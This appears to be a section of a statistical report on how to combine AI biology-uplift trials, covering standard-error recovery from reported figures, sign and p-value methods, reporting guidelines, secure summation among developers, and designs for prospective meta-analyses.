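Success counts are often the easiest figures to recover. Of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions in Active Site's trial, 79.7% in the AI arm and 62.5% in the control arm grew cells successfully. Even without the arm sizes, the only whole-number counts that fit these figures are 51 of 64 and 40 of 64. The risk ratio is therefore 1.28, and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.12.

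A confidence interval is the next best source. The analyst divides its width on the logarithmic scale by 3.92 to get the standard error, as with Active Site's interval earlier. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gives a ratio of 4.16 for the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, so the standard error is (1.927 − 0.967) / 3.92 = 0.245.

The analyst should also check that the estimate lies near the middle of the interval on the logarithmic scale. Here the midpoint corresponds to a ratio of 4.25, close to the estimate of 4.16. A large gap would suggest a typing error or an unusual method. The divisor depends on the type of interval. It is 3.29 for a 90% interval. For a 95% interval around a difference in average scores with nine people per arm, it is about 4.24, because small samples need a larger multiplier.

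Reviewers can also calculate the standard error from an exact p-value if the report gives the effect. Suppose a trial has a risk ratio of 2.0 and a two-sided p-value of 0.10. That p-value means the log risk ratio is 1.645 standard errors from zero. The natural logarithm of 2.0 is 0.693, so the standard error is 0.693 / 1.645 = 0.42.

Rounding the p-value can make this calculation inaccurate. If the authors had written "p = 0.1", the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, and the standard error anywhere from 0.35 to 0.48. The trial's weight would be almost twice as large with the smallest standard error in that range as with the largest. Readers could infer only that the standard error is below 0.35 from "p < 0.05", or above 0.35 from "not significant".

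The method can fail badly when the effect is close to zero or few people succeed. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an online post about Active Site's trial, gives a p-value of 0.759 for completing the whole workflow. An analyst who assumed this was two-sided would get a standard error of 0.77 instead of the correct 0.65. The p-value matches a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from the counts, but treating it as one-sided gives a standard error of 0.34. That is even further off and would give the trial almost four times its proper weight. The error arises because an exact test and a bell curve give quite different probabilities when there are only nine successes.

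Reading numbers off a chart is a last resort. Suppose that a scale from 0 to 100 is 500 pixels tall, the control arm's bar is 155 pixels tall, and its error bar extends another 60 pixels. The average is then 31 points and the error bar is 12 points long. Misjudging the bar's height by three pixels would change the average by only 0.6 points, but the analyst can't use the error bar without knowing what it represents. A chart with one dot per person is much better, because the analyst can read off every score and calculate the standard deviation.

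Two people should read the chart independently, because reports of the same average can differ widely. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial, the control arm's average was published as both 0.27 and 0.37.

If none of this works, the analyst can borrow a standard deviation from a similar trial or use the largest one possible. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.52 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.53 in a group of ten, so the standard error of that average is at most 0.17. The true standard error is probably much smaller, so using the maximum will probably give the trial too little weight, but never too much.

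### What "±13" could mean

The Claude 4 trial shows how much can depend on one undefined symbol. Anthropic reports 25% ± 13% for the control arm and 63% ± 13% for people using Opus 4. The 13 could be a standard deviation, a standard error or the margin of a 95% confidence interval. With nine people per arm, the three readings give these results:

| Meaning of "±13" | Standard error of each arm's average | Uplift ratio (95% interval) | Relative weight | Effect in standard deviations |
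|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.3 points | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.6) | 9 | 2.9 |
| 95% margin | 6.6 points | 2.5 (1.4 to 4.4) | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Standard error | 13 points | 2.5 (0.8 to 7.6) | 1 | 1.0 |

The ninefold difference in weight applies when the analyst pools raw points or ratios. If the analyst pools standardized mean differences, the choice of reading affects the weight less but changes the estimate almost threefold.

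The choice of reading also affects what we can conclude about safety from the trial. Anthropic had judged in advance that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The interval excludes 5 under the first two readings, but under the third it includes both thresholds and the possibility that the model made people perform worse.

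The third reading is unlikely. It implies a standard deviation of 39 points around an average of 25%, so most people in the control arm would have scored close to zero while a few scored close to 100%. Anthropic reports that every participant made at least one critical failure, which makes near-perfect scores hard to believe. The trial's weight is 2.3 times as large under one of the remaining two readings as under the other. An analyst could pool the results under each reading, but a brief clarification from Anthropic would settle which is correct.

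### When only a direction or a p-value is left

Some reports give only which arm did better. An analyst can still combine them with a sign test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would produce so many results in one direction. If AI made no difference, each trial would be equally likely to favour either arm. The probability of at least five out of six trials favouring AI would then be (6 + 1)/64, or about 0.11, and the probability of all six favouring it would be about 0.016.

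A sign test is better than a vote count of significant results because it doesn't count a trial as a "no" just for being small. Each of the invented 64-person trials from earlier in the report has about a 95% chance of favouring AI. Five such trials would all favour AI about 75% of the time, and that result has a one-sided p-value of 0.03. A majority of the five would be statistically significant only 25% of the time.

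A sign test can combine trials only if they are independent. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of its trial, reports that the AI arm did better on 16 of 17 measures. If AI had no effect, a sign test would put the chance of it doing better on at least 16 at about one in 7,300. But the 17 measures aren't independent, because they all come from the same 153 people.

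Exact p-values contain more information than the directions of the effects, and analysts can combine them in several ways. In Stouffer's method, the analyst converts each one-sided p-value to a number of standard errors, adds these up and divides the sum by the square root of the number of trials. For p-values of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, this gives (1.28 + 1.04 + 0.84)/√3 = 1.82, or a combined p-value of 0.034. Fisher's method, which is based on multiplying the p-values, gives 0.071 for the same three trials. Since the two methods can give combined p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, the analyst should choose one before seeing the results.

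The analyst first needs to convert two-sided p-values to one-sided ones. A two-sided 0.10 becomes 0.05 if the AI arm did better and 0.95 if it did worse. If the report doesn't give the direction of the effect, the analyst can't use the p-value.

A combined p-value tests whether AI had an effect in at least one trial but doesn't estimate the size of that effect. A one-sided p-value of 0.02 could come from a trial with 10 people per arm and an effect of 0.92 standard deviations, or from one with 1,000 people per arm and an effect of 0.09. The larger effect might change a decision about safeguards, but the smaller one probably wouldn't.

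If a report gives the arm sizes, the word "significant" provides some information about the size of the effect. Anthropic reports that 12 people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six controls. If Anthropic used an ordinary two-sided t-test with a threshold of 0.05, the gap between the group means must have been at least 1.06 standard deviations. This is only a lower limit, so using it as the estimate would be a mistake.

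### Is a standard error ever hazardous?

The case for publishing these statistics is that they contain almost no information about how to do the task. A description of a trial's task could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how "ten people per arm, standard deviation 0.2" could. On benchmarks, Reed and colleagues similarly argue that developers can generally redact the dangerous parts of an example question and still give readers what they need.

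Trials can be pooled without publishing the success rate at each step of a dangerous process. The best argument for withholding results is that those rates could show a misuser which step was hardest, and so where to look for help. Anthropic already publishes an overall result, the average number of critical failures out of 18, which doesn't reveal which failures were common.

The effect itself may also be sensitive, since a large one could draw the model to the attention of people who would misuse it. That might be a reason to withhold the whole result, but it isn't a reason to publish the effect without its standard error, because reporting "about twice the score" already attracts any attention the full result would.

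A harder problem arises when developers decide how much to reveal after seeing the result. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include major AI developers. Its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* accepts that researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level if a model has crossed a danger threshold. It also notes that some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Both practices are reasonable for security, but together they would mean that the trials with complete statistics were mostly the reassuring ones.

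An analyst who pooled only the complete reports would then underestimate uplift. Suppose four complete trials have a geometric mean risk ratio of 1.2 and two incomplete ones have ratios of about 2. With equal weights, the geometric mean of all six is about 1.42. Including the incomplete trials in a second analysis, with a range of assumed standard errors, is therefore better than dropping them without comment.

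### What the reporting guidelines ask for

STREAM has 28 criteria for benchmarks, including the number of questions and a measure of uncertainty. It doesn't fully cover uplift trials, but McCaslin and colleagues added an appendix about them after interviewing people who had run some. They recommend that researchers describe:

- how they chose and designed the task
- how they recruited participants, and those participants' backgrounds
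- what the study had enough statistical power to show
- what they did to prevent cheating and contamination
- participants' training in AI and earlier experience of it
- which models participants used, with which safeguards and extra tools

The recommendations cover the last item on the pooling list well, but they don't mention arm sizes or standard deviations. The appendix does refer researchers to CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for clinical trials. A team that followed CONSORT would report the number of people analysed in each group and the precision of each estimated effect, which is most of the information needed for pooling.

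The Forum's brief sorts information into three tiers. The public tier includes participants' backgrounds, the models tested, the main findings and limitations such as low statistical power. The second tier, shared with trusted networks such as government agencies and other developers, includes detailed methods. The third tier is private and covers specific weaknesses in a model. The brief says in-depth methods for uplift studies should stay in trusted networks or remain private.

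No tier mentions sample sizes or standard errors. Both seem to fit best in the public tier, because the Frontier Model Forum wants reports to state how participants performed and considers this unlikely to increase risk. It also wants reports to describe the analysis in enough detail for readers to assess the results critically, and readers can't do that without the sample size. Naming both figures in the public tier would be a small change.

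*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article from the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that benchmarks are the only biological tests whose published results readers can clearly interpret. For other kinds of test, it says, developers release too little for anyone to tell what the measured performance means. By its count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

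### Giving the data to a trusted body

Developers that won't publish the statistics could give them to an organisation that pools them and publishes only the average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a developer shows the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in its report. The statement could reassure readers that a trial was sound, but it wouldn't give them a number to pool, so the body would have to do the pooling itself.

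Meta-analysts would ideally have individual participant data, meaning each person's arm, background and result. They could then check the published figures, apply the same definition of "novice" to every trial and notice if the same contractor had taken part in two of them. They could also count how many people passed a common standard, which nobody can work out from averages.

Reviewers already get confidential access to some safety evidence, and one case suggests they can still publish an unwelcome verdict. METR (2026) used non-public material to review the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems automating research, and publicly concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. That part didn't concern biology trials. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on an earlier review, for which the reviewers had seen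 five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

One weakness of the arrangement is that developers have to agree to it, or someone has to make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a news report, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but hasn't done so.

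Privacy is a problem too. Removing names may not hide the identity of someone in a group of six specialist biologists, and participants may not have agreed to let a third party see their results.

A government body might also be more secretive than the developers. The US agency that tests Claude for nuclear risks shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic itself, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Before it receives any data, a trusted body should therefore commit to publishing the pooled estimate.

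### Sharing totals instead of trials

Developers could also pool their results without showing them to anyone. A common-effect average depends on only two totals, the sum of the trials' weights and the sum of each trial's weight multiplied by its effect. Secure summation can calculate each total while keeping every developer's contribution secret.

Suppose that developers A, B and C have trials with weights of 4, 6 and 10. Each splits its weight into three random pieces that add up to the right number, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

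| Source of the pieces | Secret weight | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | −12 | 9 |
| B | 6 | −3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 20 | −11 |
| Total | 20 | 5 | 13 | 2 |

Each developer then announces only the total of the pieces it holds. The announced numbers, 5, 13 and 2, add up to 20, which is the true total weight. (Real systems draw the pieces from a much larger range, so that a single piece gives nothing away.)

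The developers then total each weight multiplied by its effect in the same way. If their log risk ratios are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.8 + 3 + 8 = 11.8. The pooled estimate is 11.8 / 20 = 0.59, a risk ratio of 1.80, with a 95% interval from 1.16 to 2.80. The developers can estimate the between-study variance with two more totals, one of the squared weights and one of each weight multiplied by its squared effect. If the variance isn't zero, they recalculate their weights and repeat the process to get the random-effects average.

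Sharing combined totals keeps each trial's results secret only if enough developers take part. With two developers, each could subtract its own numbers from the totals and learn the other's result. With three, any two could work together to learn the third's. Adding public trials to the pool doesn't help, because anyone can subtract those as well. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed an uplift trial for only one of the seven developers it assessed, so there may not yet be enough secret trials for this to work.

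Updating the pool can also reveal a new developer's result. If a fourth developer joined and the total weight rose from 20 to 25 while the weighted sum of log risk ratios rose from 11.8 to 16.8, anyone could work out that its trial had a weight of 5 and a log risk ratio of 1, which is a risk ratio of about 2.7. Adding new trials in batches would prevent this, but the estimate would be less current.

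The most serious weakness is that nobody can check the numbers each developer enters. A developer could enter an odds ratio instead of a risk ratio, or mistake a standard deviation for a standard error, and the others would see only a plausible total. It could also deliberately enter a smaller effect than it found. An outside auditor could check each trial's numbers before the calculation, but would then see the results that the method was supposed to hide.

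## Planning trials so that they can be pooled

Many of the problems above arise because nobody designed the existing trials to be combined. In a prospective meta-analysis, several teams agree on the question, the endpoints and the analysis before they know any results. Each team then runs its own trial, and the group pools the results once everyone has reported.

Cochrane recommends considering this method for high-priority questions on which little evidence exists and more studies are likely. Misuse uplift meets all three conditions.

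### The steps

For uplift trials, the process would look like this:

1. Agree on a question, such as how much a current AI model improves novices' laboratory work compared with the internet alone.
2. Write a protocol that sets out the core endpoints, the control condition, the model versions and the pooling method, including any prior for tau.
3. Look for other planned or ongoing trials and invite their teams to join.
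4. Form a committee with a representative from each trial.
5. Run the trials separately. Each team recruits its own participants and can add endpoints of its own.
6. Pool the results of every trial, whatever they show.

According to *Step-by-step guidance on conducting prospective meta-analyses*, a trial can join a prospective meta-analysis only if its results are not yet known. This stops the collaborators from choosing trials or endpoints that favour a particular answer. Like registration, joining this early also leaves a record of any trial that never reports its results.

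Teams can start their trials separately and agree to pool them later. In *Budesonide and Surfactant Therapy Versus Surfactant Alone on Incidence of Lung Disease*, a plan for pooling trials in premature babies, the teams running the two largest trials agreed to combine their data while both trials were still recruiting. Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis* that a group can also add older trials to the new ones, although the older results don't get the same protection against selective choices.

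The agreement has to be detailed. Seidler, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the advantages of conducting a prospective meta-analysis (PMA)*, studied four trials on preventing childhood obesity that decided to pool after each had registered its own plan. Before the decision, only 18% of the outcome categories, such as diet or sleep, were in all four plans. Afterwards, 91% were covered by all four trials, but only 7% of the exact measures were the same in every trial. For example, one trial could measure physical activity by hours of outdoor play and another with an activity monitor. Uplift teams that agreed only to "grade written plans" would probably end up with several different rubrics.

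### A precedent from the pandemic

In 2020, the World Health Organization coordinated a prospective meta-analysis of corticosteroids, which are anti-inflammatory drugs, for critically ill COVID-19 patients. *Association Between Administration of Systemic Corticosteroids and Mortality Among Critically Ill Patients* (Sterne, Murthy and colleagues, 2020) combined seven trials with 1,703 patients in 12 countries. About 33% of the patients given steroids died (222 of 678), compared with 41% of those given usual care or a placebo (425 of 1,025). The pooled odds ratio for death was 0.66 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.82).

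The teams had agreed on the analysis in a protocol, which Sterne, Diaz and colleagues (2020) summarized in *Corticosteroid therapy for critically ill patients with COVID-19*. The protocol made a common-effect average the main result and a random-effects average with the Hartung-Knapp correction a secondary one. Agreeing on this in advance mattered because the random-effects odds ratio was 0.70 with an interval from 0.48 to 1.01, which just includes no effect. If the teams had chosen between the methods after seeing both results, critics could reasonably have suspected them of picking the one that gave a significant result.

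However, the analysis wasn't fully prospective, because a large British trial called RECOVERY reported its findings while the WHO group was still developing its plan. According to *Could Exogenous Insulin Ameliorate the Metabolic Dysfunction Induced by Glucocorticoids and COVID-19?*, RECOVERY supplied 59% of the patients, and the odds ratio without it was 0.77 (0.56 to 1.07). Several other trials stopped early after RECOVERY's announcement because their investigators thought withholding the drug would be unethical. The six other trials therefore give weaker independent support than one would expect from the headline result.

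Uplift trials would be harder to align than the steroid trials because a score of 60% depends on the rubric and the grader, while death means the same thing in every hospital. The steroid trials differed in timing (one counted deaths at 21 days and another at 30), but that matters much less than a difference between two rubrics. A developer can also change an AI model in the middle of a trial, whereas a dose of a drug stays the same from year to year.

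The WHO group could find trials by searching public registries, and each team had to supply little more than how many patients in each arm died and how many survived. Uplift researchers have no comparable registry, and developers may consider even simple counts confidential. The steroid trials recorded 647 deaths, while only nine people completed the main endpoint in Active Site's trial. If teams agree on an endpoint that almost nobody reaches, they will lose much of the benefit of pooling.

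*Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* describes a closer parallel. Researchers in three countries planned three trials of a school programme together, using shared outcome measures, and pooled the data on individual participants. Like AI access, a school programme can work differently depending on who uses it and how.

### More sites or more participants

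Suppose that a group of funders can afford 300 participants in total. They could pay for a few large trials or many small ones. If the *k* sites are equally large and each divides its people evenly between two arms, the standard error of the average effect is approximately

√(τ²/k + 4/N),

where *N* is the total number of participants. The effect size is the standardized mean difference, and the formula ignores the small extra uncertainty from estimating the standard deviation of scores. With a tau of 0.3, the results are:

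| Sites | People per site | Standard error | 95% margin with the Hartung-Knapp correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.21 | ±0.90 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.18 | ±0.49 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.15 | ±0.34 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.13 | ±0.26 |

The last column assumes that the results vary as much as expected. Its values shrink faster than the standard error because the correction's multiplier also falls as sites are added.

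Even with unlimited participants, three sites would have a standard error of 0.17, which is larger than that of ten sites with 30 participants each. But if tau were 0.1, the standard error would be 0.13 for three sites of 100 and 0.12 for ten sites of 30, so the extra sites would hardly be worth the trouble.

Each new site also has a fixed cost for staff, equipment and ethical review. If setting up a site costs as much as *F* participants, the most efficient number of people per site is 2√F/τ. With a τ of 0.3, this is about 30 for a desk-based trial where *F* is 20, and about 67 for a laboratory trial where *F* is 100. With a τ of 0.1, the laboratory figure rises to 200.

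These calculations assume that the sites are separate samples of the conditions that matter. Ten batches of 30 people run by one team in the same laboratory, with the same recruiter and graders, are closer to one site of 300 people than to ten separate sites.

### Elements that link the trials

A group can also improve precision by making its trials more alike. If agreement on the design reduced tau from 0.3 to 0.1, three sites of 100 would give a more precise average than ten unaligned sites of 30. Five elements would help, and each deals with a different source of incomparability:

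| Design element | What it removes or reveals | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A shared task for everyone | Differences between tasks and rubrics | More of each participant's time |
| An older model as an extra arm | Differences in how much people gain from any AI model | More participants |
| Fixed model versions | Changes to the model during or between trials | Developers must keep the versions available |
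| A standard control condition | Differences in what AI is compared with | The internet itself keeps changing |
| The same tests of skill | Differences between groups of participants | A test before random assignment |

**A shared task.** Each team could keep its own main task and add a short one that every trial uses. Suppose two trials with 100 people each find effects of 0.2 and 0.8 on their own tasks. If both find about 0.5 on the shared task, the difference probably comes from the tasks. If they find 0.2 and 0.8 on the shared task too, it more likely comes from the participants, the models or the control conditions. The standard error of the difference between two such trials is 0.28, so a gap of 0.6 is just large enough to detect. With 30 people in each trial, the standard error would be 0.52, too large for the comparison to be of much use.

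A shared task would also let researchers check whether AI's effect on one task predicts its effect on another, which they need to know before pooling different endpoints.

The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested building standardized libraries of tasks. A consortium could contribute the tasks, so that no single organisation would have to pay for all of them. One interviewee recommended asking experts and decision-makers, before a trial begins, how well each task represents the real activity and what different results would imply. Others wanted to score the parts of a task separately, as Active Site did.

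**An older model.** Adding an arm with the same older model to each trial helps show whether a group is unusually good at using AI. The control arm can't show this because it only measures how well people do without AI. Suppose that in trial X the older model adds 0.3 standard deviations and new model P adds 0.5, while in trial Y the older model adds 0.6 and new model Q adds 0.8. Measured against the control arms, Q looks better than P by 0.3. But each new model beats the older one by 0.2, which suggests that trial Y's participants or task allowed larger gains from any model.

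The WHO group planned to use a similar link. One steroid trial had randomly assigned some patients to high doses and others to low doses, so the group could use it to connect trials that had tested only one dose.

The extra arm means that a trial needs more people to reach the same precision. With 90 people in two arms, the standard error for the new model's uplift is 0.21. Dividing the same people among three arms raises it to 0.26, and bringing it back to 0.21 would take 135 people. The older model also has to remain available for years. A model with public weights would be a good choice, because every team could keep its own copy.

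**Fixed versions.** One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. A team that missed such a change during a three-month study would be "comparing apples and oranges". If the update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison between arms can still be fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system. If it reaches participants at different times, some of them are effectively in a different trial, because they are using a different version from the others.

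The proposed solution is versioned snapshots, which are copies of a model that stay the same throughout the study. Developers could guarantee access to a snapshot, label it clearly and, if the model is sensitive, provide it through a secure research environment. The snapshot should also include the filters, instructions and tools around the model, since changes to any of them can affect the results.

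**The control condition.** Practitioners suggested standard sets of tools that control groups may use in common settings. For a biology trial, the protocol could allow one search engine with AI summaries turned off, a list of scientific databases and no help from other people. To enforce this, teams could issue restricted laptops or block AI sites on the network. They could also let participants admit to cheating without penalty after the trial. Because the web keeps changing, the protocol should record the date and the tools.

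If every team gives the same short tests of biology and AI skill before random assignment, analysts can compare novices in one trial with similar novices in another. The comparison works best with individual participant data. Adjusting for the initial scores also makes each trial more precise. If they have a correlation of 0.5 with final scores, the adjustment reduces the standard error by about 13%, as much as recruiting a third more people would.

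### What the 2026 guidelines require

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a guideline on making studies easy to combine. It recommends reporting averages, standard deviations, the number of people in each group and exact p-values, which would fill most of the gaps in the system cards. It also recommends that researchers plan for sharing participant-level data and specify in advance the features that might change the effect.

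Other guidelines in the set would make the trials themselves more alike:

- Choose one primary outcome before the trial starts.
- Use the same scoring criteria for both arms, and if the criteria have to change, report the results under both versions.
- Measure participants' subject knowledge and AI skill before random assignment.
- Keep people in their assigned arm for the main analysis, even if they didn't follow the rules.
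- Use graders who don't know which arm produced the work, and check that they agree with each other.

The advice on sample size is a strong argument for collaboration. The guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations with a p-value threshold of 0.005. A single trial would need about 330 people to have 80% power for an effect of 0.4, which is three times the median in Paskov and colleagues' sample. To detect an average effect of 0.4 across varied trials, a group would need about 11 trials of 110 people if tau is 0.3, but only four if tau is 0.1. (These figures treat tau as known, so real groups would need somewhat more.)

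But the guidelines don't specify a task or a control condition, so two teams could follow all 33 and still produce results that shouldn't be averaged together. The framework is also untested and, by its own account, needs expert review and pilot studies before anyone uses it to design trials or inform policy.

### Who could coordinate the trials

Government institutes already write shared guidance on testing AI models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice* covers tests that a computer can grade. It leaves uplift studies out of scope and refers readers to guidance from RAND, though the network may cover them in future. One rule in *Best Practice*, to use the same scoring criteria and graders for everything being compared, would transfer easily to a joint trial.

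Paskov and colleagues report that teams in the field keep reinventing methods because they lack shared baselines, tested measures and common platforms. Company-specific trials and research incentives also discourage people from sharing what they have learned. They argue that governments and charitable funders are best placed to pay for trials of several developers' models, since no single company has much reason to. Active Site's trial shows that such trials are practical.

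A funder could make much of this happen without a new international agreement. It could require each team it supports to include the shared task, use the standard skill tests and report its results to a common analyst. Developers might join if they could submit confidential results to a trusted body.

### Objections to standardization

The solution to a standard task can leak into a model's training data, in which case the AI arm may do well because the model has memorized the answer. Tasks can also become so easy that every new model gets nearly full marks. The government network recommends keeping test questions private to reduce the risk of leaks. The people who maintain task libraries could also replace some of the tasks each year and keep the rest, as school examiners do when they reuse a few questions to compare one year's test with the next. Neither measure fully prevents leaks, because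 every participant sees the task and a large programme could involve hundreds of participants.

A coordinated analysis can be fast, which partly answers the concern that agreement takes too long when models change within months. The WHO group published its results about eight weeks after the last patient follow-up, although it had the urgency of a pandemic and an endpoint that needed almost no discussion. Uplift researchers would probably need longer the first time, but they could then reuse most of the protocol, keeping the same tasks, control condition and skill tests and substituting the latest model in each new trial. A few months of negotiation is also short compared with a trial like Active Site's, which took more than a year.

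The group wouldn't have to wait for every trial before looking at the average. With ordinary methods, testing for significance after each of five trials of equal size raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* describes a method that allows the average to be updated and tested as trials arrive, without fixing their number in advance. The method works best when the trials are similar.

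I find the objection about shared errors more worrying. Suppose any endpoint misstates real-world uplift by about 0.3 standard deviations, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If ten trials use ten different endpoints with unrelated errors, the error in their average is typically about 0.09. If all ten use the same endpoint, the error stays at 0.3. The trials would also agree closely, so the estimate of tau would be low and the pooled result would look more trustworthy than it is. Part of the apparent benefit of standardization would then come from hiding disagreement between endpoints.

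Paskov and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that task libraries could lead researchers to study what is easy to measure instead of what matters. They also argue that policy should rest on several studies with different methods. This is a good reason to vary the trials, but they can still have one task in common. If each team used the shared task alongside its own, the group could compare the two sets of results. A large effect on the shared task and small effects on most of the others would suggest that the shared task exaggerates uplift.
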